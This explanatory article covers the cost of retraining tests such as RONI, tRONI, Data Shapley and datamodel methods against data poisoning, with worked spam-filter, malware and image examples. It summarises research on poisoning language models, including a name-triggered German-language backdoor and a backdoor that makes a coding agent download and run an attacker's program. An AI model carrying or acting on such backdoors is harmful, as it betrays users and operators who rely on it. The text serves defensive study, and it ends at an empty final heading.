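# The computational cost of retraining-based defences against data poisoning

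## Data poisoning and the idea of testing each data point

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. It is one of the two main kinds of attack on systems that learn from data, which are studied in the field of adversarial machine learning. The other kind, evasion, uses deceptive inputs against a model that has already been trained. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers have since developed attacks on spam filters, malware classifiers, image recognition and language processing.

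One group of defences uses retraining tests. The defender trains one model with a piece of data and another without it, compares the two, and excludes the piece if it makes the model markedly worse. This is about as direct as a check on training data can be, but it requires at least one training run for each piece checked.

### A filter that trains on its own mail

A machine-learning spam filter is trained on messages already correctly labelled "spam" or "legitimate". Training produces a model that can label new messages. To measure the model's accuracy, the developer runs it on a validation set, which consists of labelled messages held back from training, and counts how many it labels correctly. The validation messages have to be separate from the training messages because a model can score well on its own training examples by memorising them.

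*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, a free spam filter. In its scenario, an organisation pools everyone's incoming mail and retrains the filter on it regularly, such as once a week, to keep up with changes in spam and ordinary correspondence. Anyone who can email the organisation can therefore supply training data. Labelling the messages correctly does not prevent the attack, because the attacker's messages really are spam and the damage comes from the words in them.

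SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *l* the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the raw score is *s* / (*s* + *l*). Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "tender" occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.001 / 0.011, or about 0.09, so the filter treats it as evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages containing "tender". After the next retraining, the word occurs in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.67. The filter smooths the word scores slightly and combines those of the most informative words into a message score. By default, it files messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure". It is now more likely to file a genuine invitation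 to tender as unsure or spam, although nobody has changed its code or mislabelled a message.

### Attacks on everything, on one thing, and on a hidden signal

Poisoning attacks differ in whose predictions they spoil, and the difference largely settles whether a retraining test can catch them.

An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers the accuracy of the whole model until it is useless. One example is the dictionary attack that Nelson and colleagues tested on SpamBayes. SpamBayes scores each word independently, so adding a word to a message never weakens the attack, and an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's correspondence does best to include every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. With the Usenet list, controlling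 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages was enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The percentage of messages makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it is, because the attack messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail together.

A targeted attack aims to affect only a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who sends spam full of a rival's company name, products and staff so that the rival's bid will be filtered as spam. They tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, adding 300 attack messages to a clean mailbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

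Backdoor attacks plant a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can later add to any input to make the model give a wrong answer. The standard example is a classifier of road signs. The attacker puts a small yellow sticker on some of the training images and relabels them. The trained model then reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit when a stop sign carries such a sticker. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that both targeted and backdoor attacks leave the model accurate on clean samples, so ordinary test results give little hint of the attack.

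### What a data point contributes

The contribution of a data point is the change in the model's measured performance that the point causes by being in the training set. For a point *z*, a training set *D* and a validation set *V*:

contribution of *z* = score on *V* of the model trained on *D* with *z* − score on *V* of the model trained on *D* without *z*

The score is usually accuracy, the share of validation examples that the model labels correctly. If a filter trained without a certain message labels 190 of 200 validation messages correctly, and one trained with it labels 170 correctly, the message has a contribution of 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10. The contribution is positive if adding the point raises the score and negative if adding it lowers the score. The same formula works for a group of points. A message's contribution depends on the other data in *D* and on the examples in *V*.

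The formula is useful to a defender because it measures the harm data cause, without requiring a description of what poison looks like. A filter for suspicious messages needs such a description, such as unusual length or odd vocabulary, and an attacker who learns the rule can write messages that avoid detection. The formula also requires only a training procedure and a way to score the result, so it applies to both a word-counting filter and a neural network, regardless of how the model works internally.

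The defender must instead describe good performance, using a validation set. This works well for detecting a dictionary attack, which makes the filter misclassify ordinary mail, because the validation set consists of ordinary mail. It works badly for detecting the crooked contractor's attack on a rival's bid. Unless the validation set happens to contain something close to that bid, the filter scores about as well with the attack messages as without them, so their measured contribution is near zero. Backdoors are even harder to detect this way. A validation set of clean road signs contains no stickers, and a defender who knew to add correctly labelled signs with yellow stickers would already have found the trigger.

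Some attacks harm something accuracy does not measure. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes one that makes the model slower to answer while its answers stay correct. A defender could catch this attack by measuring response time instead of accuracy, but would first have to think of doing so.

The validation set must also be free of poison. Suppose that a few dictionary messages, labelled as spam, slip into it. A filter that has learned from the poison to treat every word as a sign of spam will classify those messages correctly, so the test will count the poison as helpful. Contribution tests therefore rely on trusted data, meaning data that the defender assumes to be free of poison, at least for scoring and in some designs for the training set *D* as well. Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning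 Attacks*, call the need for a clean dataset the Achilles heel of many detection methods. In the mail example, somebody would have to read and label the messages by hand, though checking a few hundred is easier than checking a mailbox of 10,000.

Contribution tests are one of several families of defence. Outlier filtering removes points that lie far from the others before training. It takes no retraining, but Razmi and Xiong observe that most such detectors suit one kind of attack, either altered labels or altered content, and attackers have evaded them by placing poisoned points close together so that each looks normal beside its neighbours. Robust training changes the learning procedure so that no small set of points can change the model much, for example by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. Model inspection examines the finished model for signs of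 a backdoor. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists six families, adding methods that repair a model, reconstruct a trigger or clean the inputs at the time of use. It classes RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), the best-known contribution test, as robust training. NIST classes RONI as data cleaning, under the mistaken name "Region of Non-Interest", and Razmi and Xiong give contribution-based methods their own heading. RONI fits robust training and data cleaning about equally well, since the defender trains models to decide which data to throw away.

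### Fixed datasets and data that keep arriving

The work required by a contribution test depends on how the data reach the model. In the simplest case, the developer gathers a fixed dataset, screens it once (decides which data may enter or stay), and then trains the model. A fixed dataset can still contain poison, particularly if it comes from the open internet. NIST notes that an attacker with modest funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

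Under periodic retraining, the developer trains a fresh model at intervals on the data collected so far, as with the weekly spam filter. Razmi and Xiong describe a common pattern in which the system stores users' data in a buffer and retrains the model when the buffer holds enough. NIST describes another case in industrial plants, where detectors watch control systems for signs of a cyberattack. Operators often retrain these detectors on readings from the running plant because normal readings drift over the years. An attacker who can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to accept them, so that a later real attack passes unnoticed.

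Online learning updates the existing model with each new point or small batch, without retraining it from scratch. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, adjusted itself in real time to what users wrote to it. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. NIST also describes two other real incidents. In one, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to poison the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. In the other, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which led to misclassification of that family. In all three incidents, the attackers crafted their data after the system's release and relied on the system continuing to update.

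Recent commercial systems have shortened the cycle. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts what a programmer will do next. When the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on the record of accepted and rejected suggestions using online reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and releases new versions to users throughout the day.

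Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, in a similar way. Cursor says Composer usually receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Daily Dose of DS, a data science teaching site, reports, based on the company's March 2026 account, that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. People supply training signals by using these products, much as people who send mail supply training messages to the spam filter. Cursor calls its approach unusual and says most other language model providers train on static datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months.

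Such a schedule leaves little time for retraining tests. To measure the contribution of every point in a fixed set of 10,000, a defender needs 10,000 training runs, each leaving out a different point, plus one run on the full set for comparison. This is tolerable for a filter that counts words, but for a model that takes a day to train, the runs would take about 27 years if done one after another. Razmi and Xiong judge such retraining impractical, especially when possibly poisoned data keep coming in.

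Suppose that only one in a thousand of Tab's requests became a training point, and that a training run took one second, which is far less than a language model needs. Testing one day's 400,000 points would then take more than four and a half days of computing. A defender with a single machine would fall further behind every day, and so has to find out how much of that computing can be skipped and how much poison would get through as a result.

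## Reject On Negative Impact: one retraining test per data point

RONI comes from the same 2008 paper as the attacks on SpamBayes. The defence runs a retraining test on each new message before the filter learns from it, and rejects the message if it markedly lowers the filter's accuracy. The test trains filters on small random samples of mail, whereas a leave-one-out test would use the whole mailbox. The size of these samples affects both what RONI can detect and how much computation it needs.

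### The first version

To test one candidate, Nelson and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the mail already supplied for training.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the validation messages and count the errors.
4. Repeat with fresh draws until there are five comparisons, and average the change in errors.
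5. Reject the candidate if the average shows a large enough loss.

They tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack messages (15 repetitions of each of seven variants of the dictionary attack). Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter labelled correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. Any threshold between these two numbers rejects every attack message and none of the ordinary spam.

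Only about 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so a loss of 4.4 is surprisingly large for a harmless spam message. It is this large because one message has a big effect on a sample of 20. SpamBayes smooths its word scores by treating each word as if it had one extra observation with a neutral score of 0.5. If *n* training messages contain the word and its raw score is *p*, the smoothed score is (0.5 + *np*) / (1 + *n*). A word that appears nowhere in the sample therefore scores exactly 0.5, and the filter ignores it, along with every other word scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding a spam candidate that contains the word makes *n* and *p* both 1 and raises the score to 0.75, which counts as evidence of spam. If the candidate contains a word found in one of the ten legitimate messages and none of the ten spam messages, that word's score rises from 0.25 to 0.48, so the filter stops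 treating it as evidence that a message is legitimate.

An ordinary spam message does this to the few hundred words it contains, while a dictionary message does it to nearly every word in the validation set. But in the mailbox of 10,000 from the previous section, one extra spam message would move the raw score of "tender" only from 0.09 to 0.11. A test on the whole mailbox would barely detect a single dictionary message, although a hundred of them together ruin the filter. The small sample makes the effect of one message visible, but it also magnifies the effects of harmless messages, and the result depends heavily on which 20 messages are in the sample. The test therefore averages over five draws.

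Nelson and colleagues called these experiments preliminary. They concluded that a simple threshold would work after seeing the results, and they measured the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 with only one filter, one collection of mail and one choice of sample sizes. They also tested no ordinary legitimate messages as candidates, so the experiment could not show how often RONI would reject them.

### A threshold set by calibration

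A defender who changes the sample size or the filter needs a new threshold. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes a version of RONI that calculates the threshold from the mail itself. This version builds on one in a master's thesis by Udam Saini, one of Nelson's co-authors in 2008.

The defender starts with a set of trusted messages. Nelson used about 1,000, half of them spam, and set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages for calibration. From the remaining 950 he drew three pairs of samples, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for validation. For every candidate message and every pair, he compared a filter trained on the 100 training messages with one trained on those 100 plus the candidate. He recorded the change in the number of spam messages correctly labelled and the change in the number of legitimate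 messages correctly labelled, and averaged each over the three pairs.

Each calibration message then goes through the same test as the candidates, which gives the defender 50 examples of how an innocent message affects the filter. The threshold for each of the two changes is the calibration median minus three standard deviations, and RONI rejects a candidate that falls below either threshold. Suppose the calibration messages reduce the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by a median of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The threshold is then a drop of 2.0, so RONI rejects a candidate that causes a drop of 3.

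The calibration set, like the validation set, must be free of poison. One bad calibration message hardly moves the median, but it shifts the standard deviation much more. If 49 innocent messages have effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one dictionary message makes the filter classify 20 fewer legitimate messages correctly, the standard deviation of all 50 is about 3. The threshold then rises from a loss of 3 messages to about 9, so moderately harmful candidates get through.

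Nelson tested the method on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 messages based on email from the energy company Enron. He first gave RONI 1,000 ordinary messages, and it wrongly rejected 2.8% of the legitimate ones and 3.1% of the spam. If the effects of ordinary messages followed a bell curve, a cut-off at three standard deviations would reject fewer than 3 in 1,000, even though a message could fail either of two thresholds. The actual rate was about ten times higher, so extreme effects are evidently more common than a bell curve predicts. At the same rate, an organisation that screened 10,000 new messages would throw away about 300 good ones.

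The loss did less damage to the filter than one might expect. Training only on the candidates that passed, rather than on all 1,000, reduced the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly from 97% to 95% but raised the share of spam labelled correctly from 80% to 87%. The improvement on spam suggests that training on some innocent messages makes the filter worse at recognising spam. However, the share of legitimate mail filed as "unsure" rose from 2.5% to 4.6%, and most users would rather see a little more spam than lose legitimate mail.

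RONI rejected every dictionary message, and this time each had an effect more than five standard deviations from the median. Nelson also measured the damage that this prevented. He poisoned mailboxes of about 1,000 messages so that 1% of the training data came from the attacker. The filter then labelled only 66% of legitimate mail correctly when the attack message was a standard English dictionary, 47% when it was the list of common Usenet words, and 4.6% when it was a simulated message containing every possible word. After RONI screened the training data, the figure was 95% in all three cases, the same as with no attack.

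RONI may also slow the filter's learning, an effect these numbers do not measure, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning*, a journal article reporting the same experiments. A new kind of spam may look unlike earlier spam and rather like some legitimate mail. When a user labels it correctly, the test finds that training on it lowers accuracy on the existing validation messages, so RONI rejects the examples the filter needs to learn from. They could not say how often this would happen in practice.

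### Counting the training runs

One trial of the calibrated version tests 1,000 candidates and 50 calibration messages, each on three pairs of samples. If the defender trains both filters for every comparison, this takes

(1,000 + 50) × 3 × 2 = 6,300 training runs.

Nearly half of these runs are unnecessary, because the filter without the candidate is the same for every message tested on a given pair, so the defender can train it once and reuse it. That leaves three "without" filters and 3,150 "with" filters, or 3,153 runs. Nelson ran five such trials in each of 20 rounds of cross-validation, with a different part of the data used for testing in each round. The complete baseline experiment therefore takes 630,000 runs without reuse, or 315,300 with it.

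Barreno and colleagues report that RONI increased training time roughly a hundredfold because they trained a full filter several times for each message. They had not tried to optimise the code or run the tests in parallel, though the tests are independent and would be easy to divide among machines. They did not settle whether the defence is worth the extra computation, which depends on the resources available and the risk of attack.

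A hundredfold increase was manageable because each run involved only about 100 messages, and training SpamBayes on a message means little more than adding one to the count for each distinct word in it.

Because SpamBayes learns by counting, the defender can also avoid much more work than by reusing the "without" filters. Counts do not depend on message order, and Nelson notes that SpamBayes reaches the same model whether it trains on all the messages at once or one after another. The defender can therefore make the "with" filter by adding the candidate's words to the existing counts, then score the validation messages and subtract the words again. The 6,300 full runs process about 630,000 messages in total. Updating counts reduces this to 300 messages for the three samples and 3,150 single-message additions. Most of the remaining work is scoring, since each of the 3,153 filters still has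 to label 100 validation messages.

This shortcut works for few other learners. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, each starting from the weights left by the one before. Training a finished network on the candidate therefore gives a different model from training with the candidate included throughout. To find out what effect the candidate would have had, the defender has to train again from the start. The experiments that established RONI, by contrast, used a learner that can be retrained exactly with almost no computation.

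### Attacks on a single message

RONI did poorly against the focused attack, in which the crooked contractor from the previous section sends spam full of words from a rival's bid. The 2008 version could not distinguish these messages from ordinary spam. The calibrated version rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew 10% of the words in the target message, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them.

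Both Nelson and Barreno et al. report the following figures for how often the filter still labelled the target message as legitimate. The figures are averages over 35 focused attacks in which the attacker again controlled 1% of the training data.

| Target's words known to the attacker | Labelled legitimate without RONI | Labelled legitimate with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
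| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

A well-informed attacker does slightly worse against RONI because an attack message containing more of the target's words has more in common with other legitimate mail, so it is more likely to cause errors in the validation set. Even so, the attack on a fully known message worked about four times in five.

Adding the target, or a message very like it, to the validation set would be difficult without knowing what the attacker is after, and it might still not expose the attack. Suppose one of the 50 or so legitimate validation messages is an exact copy of the rival's bid. A completely successful attack on the bid adds one error. If the copy appears in only one of the three validation samples, the average loss is a third of a message. In the 2008 experiment, harmless spam could cause a loss of more than four. RONI has to tolerate the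 ordinary variation between messages, so it can easily miss an attack meant to change only one label.

Nelson also studied the opposite kind of attack, called "pseudospam", which aims to get spam past the filter. The attacker sends harmless-looking messages, with text taken from newspapers or books, under the same kind of headers as the spam to come. If users accept these messages as legitimate and the filter trains on them, it learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail. When the messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter labelled more than 80% of the attacker's later spam as legitimate or unsure, compared with about 10% before. Nelson gives no RONI results for this attack, but he found that it barely affected how the filter labelled other people's spam or ordinary mail, so a validation set drawn from general mail would probably show little of its effect.

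Even the dictionary attack might be harder to catch if its messages were shorter. In a mailbox of 10,000, 101 attack messages built from the 25,000 most common Usenet words made the filter misclassify 19% of legitimate mail, about as much as an English dictionary almost four times as long (18%). Nelson notes that an attacker could avoid a limit on message size by splitting the dictionary among many shorter messages. This would also reduce the effect of each message in a RONI test, possibly to the level of ordinary spam. He did not test RONI against split dictionaries, so its perfect record covers only whole ones.

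### Testing against a known victim

If general accuracy is too blunt a measure for targeted attacks, the defender can look at the target alone. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) introduces a variant of RONI that does this, called target-aware RONI, or tRONI. The defender must already know of a specific input that the model has misclassified, and its correct label. For example, somebody has to discover that the rival's bid went to the spam folder before the test can begin. tRONI can therefore find the cause of a known error, but it cannot screen data against an attack whose target is still unknown.

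tRONI takes the training set, the misclassified target and a list of thresholds, from lenient to strict. For each training example, it draws *n* small random subsets of the training data, using only subsets that produce a classifier that labels the target correctly. It adds the example to each subset and trains *n* new classifiers. If the share of these that mislabel the target exceeds the current threshold, tRONI discards the example. After testing every example, it repeats the process on the remaining ones with a stricter threshold. The first pass removes the most damaging examples, and later passes look for subtler ones in cleaner data. The subsets have to be small for the same reason as in RONI.

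Suciu and colleagues tested tRONI against StingRay, a targeted attack they had developed. In one scenario, an attacker wants a malware detector to classify a malicious Android app as harmless. StingRay takes harmless apps that resemble the malicious one and adds a few of its features to each, such as permission to read the user's contacts. Each altered app contains only a small part of the suspicious pattern, but different apps contain different parts, so a detector trained on them learns to treat the whole pattern as harmless. The attacker does not need to control the labels. When Suciu and colleagues submitted altered versions of apps that VirusTotal had classified as harmless, it still classified 89% of them as harmless.

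In StingRay, the attacker also runs a retraining test, training small models with and without the altered examples and discarding any example that does too much damage individually, since a defender using RONI might notice it. This takes much less computation for the attacker than for the defender. The attacker tests only the examples they have made, usually a few dozen, and can test them in batches, while the defender has to test every example because they don't know which ones were altered.

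Suciu and colleagues ran the attack on four systems: an image classifier, the malware detector, a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit, and one that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. A defence counts here as repairing an attack if the model labels the target correctly again after the defence has cleaned the training data.

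| System | Average poisoned examples per attack | Attacks that succeeded | Repaired by RONI | Repaired by tRONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 16 | 70% | too costly to run | too costly to run |
| Malware | 77 | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Exploits | 7 | 6% | 0% | 40% |
| Data breaches | 18 | 34% | timed out | 20% |

For this comparison, Suciu and colleagues adapted RONI to work without a clean validation set, because they considered it unrealistic to assume that one would be available. RONI might have done somewhat better with trusted data, but probably not by much, because StingRay caused very little general damage for it to detect. The malware detector kept 99% of its normal performance under attack, and the exploit predictor kept practically all of it.

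tRONI did better, but its best result came at a high price. In repairing 40% of the attacks on the exploit predictor, it removed so much useful data that the predictor kept only 67% of its normal performance. The attacker in that case could change only the Twitter posts and had used few examples, which made each one easier to detect. On malware, where the attacker spread the pattern over 77 apps on average, most of the apps were individually too weak to change the target's label. Stricter thresholds caught more of them but also rejected more innocent examples, and an attacker can respond by making each poisoned example weaker still. Any test that adds one example at a time has this difficulty with examples that do their harm only in combination.

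Running time was already a problem on these fairly small systems. RONI timed out on many of the malware attacks, so the figures for that system come from the 97 successful attacks on which it finished. Neural networks add another difficulty, because training twice on identical data can give different results. Suciu and colleagues found this with their image classifier, because the software did not always process the examples in the same order. A defender would therefore need to train several times with an image and several times without it to separate its effect from chance.

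Neither defence was run on the image classifier. Each would have required training more than 50,000 networks for every threshold. Even if each network took only one minute to train, that would take almost 35 days per threshold.

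## How the number and price of retrainings grow

The cost of a retraining test is the number of training runs multiplied by the price of each run. Leave-one-out on a dataset of *n* points needs *n* + 1 runs. If training takes a fixed amount of work *a* for each point in the training set, each of the *n* runs without one point costs *a*(*n* − 1), the comparison run on the full set costs *an*, and the total is

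*n* × *a*(*n* − 1) + *an* = *an*²

Doubling the dataset therefore quadruples the computation, because there are twice as many points to test and each test requires training on twice as much data. Razmi and Xiong call this method "enumerative retraining".

RONI avoids quadratic growth by training on small samples, whose size doesn't depend on the size of the mailbox. For each candidate message, Nelson's calibrated version trains three new filters on 101 messages each, so the total amount of training grows in proportion to *n*. The table leaves out the calibration messages and the computation needed for scoring.

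| Messages to test | Messages processed by leave-one-out | Messages processed by RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.3 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 300 million |

The number of training runs alone can be a misleading measure of computation, because runs can differ in how much data they process. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) counts 1,000 model fits for RONI on a dataset of 1,000 points and two for its own defence. The figure of 1,000 fits leave-one-out better than RONI. RONI trains about 3,000 filters but processes less than a third as much data as leave-one-out would.

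Their own defence trains a model on the whole dataset, discards the examples whose labels the model gives a very low probability, and trains again. On seven small datasets with 10% poison, it raised average accuracy from 89% to 94%, close to the 96% reached on clean data. Both attacks they tested change labels, which the defence is designed to detect. It would probably do worse against the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, because that attack's messages are correctly labelled as spam.

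### What small samples lose

Müller and colleagues also warn that RONI can overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features. This makes harmless candidates look harmful, as in the SpamBayes test with samples of 20 messages.

The opposite error is also possible. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that has little effect until the training set also contains plenty of clean data. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned (trained further) on them alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of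 the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

They suggest the following explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model cannot tell which of the two goes with German, and training favours the task. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which leaves the name. In their simplified statistical model, the share of the German habit that appears on prompts with the name is

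*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*b* + *qm*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *b* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link German to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose *b* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With these values and *q* = 1, the result for 5,000 poisoned examples is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples.

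The same formula roughly predicts what a retraining test would find, although Clarke and colleagues did not test RONI. Adding one poisoned example to a sample of 100 clean ones gives *L* = 0.07%. Removing one of the 5,000 from the full training set lowers *L* by about 0.0035 percentage points. Either change would be very hard to measure, even for a defender who already knew to put the name Michael in the validation set.

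The effect also occurs in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them all 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier classified 10% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the figure to 60%.

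### Random variation between runs

Suciu and colleagues found that their image classifier varied randomly between training runs, so a defender must repeat each test and compare averages. Fixing the random seed does not avoid this, because leaving out one point changes which examples the network processes together from then on.

Suppose the number of images a model labels correctly in a 10,000-image validation set varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20, and one poisoned training image lowers that number by one on average. The average of *r* runs has a standard error of 20/√*r*, so for a loss of one label to equal three standard errors, *r* must be (3 × 20)² = 3,600. The defender can reuse the runs on the full dataset for every test, but still needs 3,600 runs for each point left out. Testing 10,000 training points therefore takes about 36 million runs, compared with 10,001 for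 leave-one-out without repetition.

Halving the effect of a point quadruples the number of repetitions needed. A single point usually has less effect in a larger dataset. If that effect shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* while the random variation stays the same, the number of repetitions grows with *n*² and the total computation with *n*⁴.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example of random variation hiding the effect of a much larger change in the amount of poison. They trained language models to work as agents that run commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that makes the agent download and run an attacker's program. Training a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was expensive enough that they did only one run for each of the lower amounts of poison. The backdoor worked on 1.4% of test prompts with 2,500 poisoned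 documents but on only 0.8% with about 50,000, a reversal they attribute to chance. A defender comparing these two models would have concluded that more poison made the attack weaker.

### Masking

A leave-one-out test can also fail when training is deterministic. Suppose a spam filter trained without poison labels 95% of validation messages correctly, and an attacker adds two copies of a message to the training set. Either copy alone lowers accuracy to 75%, and both together also lower it to 75%. Removing one copy therefore doesn't change accuracy, and the test measures each copy's contribution as zero, an effect called masking.

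Testing every pair of points would expose the two copies, but 1,000 points make 499,500 pairs. The attacker can also send three copies instead, and 1,000 points make more than 166 million groups of three.

A more systematic solution is to measure each point's contribution to every possible subset of the other points, and average the results. Ghorbani and Zou proposed this in 2019 under the name Data Shapley, after a rule from economics for dividing a joint profit among partners. If *v*(*S*) is the validation score of a model trained on subset *S*, the value of a point *z* is

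φ(*z*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *z*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over all subsets *S* that do not contain *z*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such subsets of size |*S*|, so every subset size has equal weight. In the example with two copies, each copy contributes −20 percentage points if it enters the training set before the other and 0 if it enters afterwards. The average is −10 points for each copy, so neither masks the other's effect.

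An exact calculation requires a score for all 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,048,576 for 20 points and more than a billion for 30. In practice, the defender samples. In one method, the defender puts the points in a random order, adds them to the training set one at a time, and retrains after each addition. The change in score is credited to the point just added. The defender repeats this with new random orders and averages the changes credited to each point. One order takes *n* runs on training sets that grow from one point to *n*. The total compute is about *an*²/2, half that of a complete leave-one-out test.

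The number of orders needed depends on the attack. If the attacker sends 100 copies instead of two, a given copy comes before all the others in only 1 in 100 orders. Its value is −0.2 percentage points, and it takes about 900 orders for that average to be three standard errors from zero, ignoring random variation in training. With 1,000 points in the dataset, this requires 900,000 runs and about 450 times as much computation as leave-one-out.

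Ghorbani and Zou save some computation by stopping each pass once the score is close to the full dataset's score and assigning the remaining points a value of zero for that pass. Later methods estimate Shapley values within a single training run.

### A backdoor defence that trains 100,000 models

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The attacks poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the images. For each attack, the researchers trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the images.

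For every training image, Khaddaj and colleagues recorded how strongly each model favoured that image's label. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts this number from the list of images in the model's training half. The formula's weight for each training image estimates how much including that image changes the prediction on the image being measured. Each of these runs gives some information about all 50,000 images, rather than only one as in a leave-one-out run.

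Training 100,000 models on 25,000 images each takes as much computation as training 50,000 models on 50,000 images each. The defence therefore needs almost exactly as much computation as leave-one-out, but uses it more effectively. Each image is used to train about half of the models and left out of the rest, so random variation largely averages out. The number of other poisoned images also varies from model to model, which reduces masking.

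Images with the same trigger reinforce one another, because a model trained on some of them more readily gives the attacker's label to the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that this effect is stronger for the trigger than for any natural feature in the data, and search for the group of images that reinforce one another most. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so they run an approximate search from 1,000 random starting points for each of several group sizes. They then discard the 10% of images that appear most often in the results, or 20% for one of the heavier attacks. The method needs no clean validation set because it scores models on the training images themselves.

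Without a defence, the models correctly labelled between 11% and 76% of images with a trigger. With the defence, they correctly labelled between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Although the defence used 100,000 models, it did slightly worse than an earlier one, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, on six of the attacks, for both kinds of image. Its clearest gain over the earlier defence was against an attack that poisoned 10% of the images without changing their labels, where accuracy on triggered images was 85% rather than 71%.

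Masking occurred again in one experiment. When 5% of the images carried a certain trigger, a random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding more made no difference to the model. Khaddaj and colleagues knew which images they had poisoned, so they could check whether the fitted weights distinguished these from the clean ones. A poisoned image ranked above a clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained the models on 30% of the data instead of half, this rose to 99%. In another experiment with the same share of poison, random halves worked well. A defender who does not know the attack may therefore have to try several subset sizes, training 100,000 models for each.

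### Measured energy use

Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, measured the electricity used by a voting ensemble on CIFAR-10, with each model trained on a separate part of the images. Splitting the images into 500 parts instead of 15 raised electricity use by over 200 watt-hours, or just over 10%. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on electricity use.

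Training 33 times as many models added only 10% to the total computation because each model had proportionately less data. If training takes an amount of computation *a* per point, *k* models each trained on *n*/*k* points take *k* × *an*/*k* = *an* in total, whatever the value of *k*. The extra 10% presumably comes from starting and managing more runs. The larger number of parts had a much greater effect on accuracy, which fell from about 80% with 15 parts to about 50% with 500.

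Losada and colleagues compared only these two settings and did not measure the energy used to train an undefended model. Their figures imply that one pass through the training procedure uses roughly 2 kilowatt-hours in total. If an ordinary training run on the full dataset uses about the same, leave-one-out on 50,000 images would use about 100,000 kilowatt-hours on the same kind of computer. Repeating the runs to average out random variation would use more.

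### Language models

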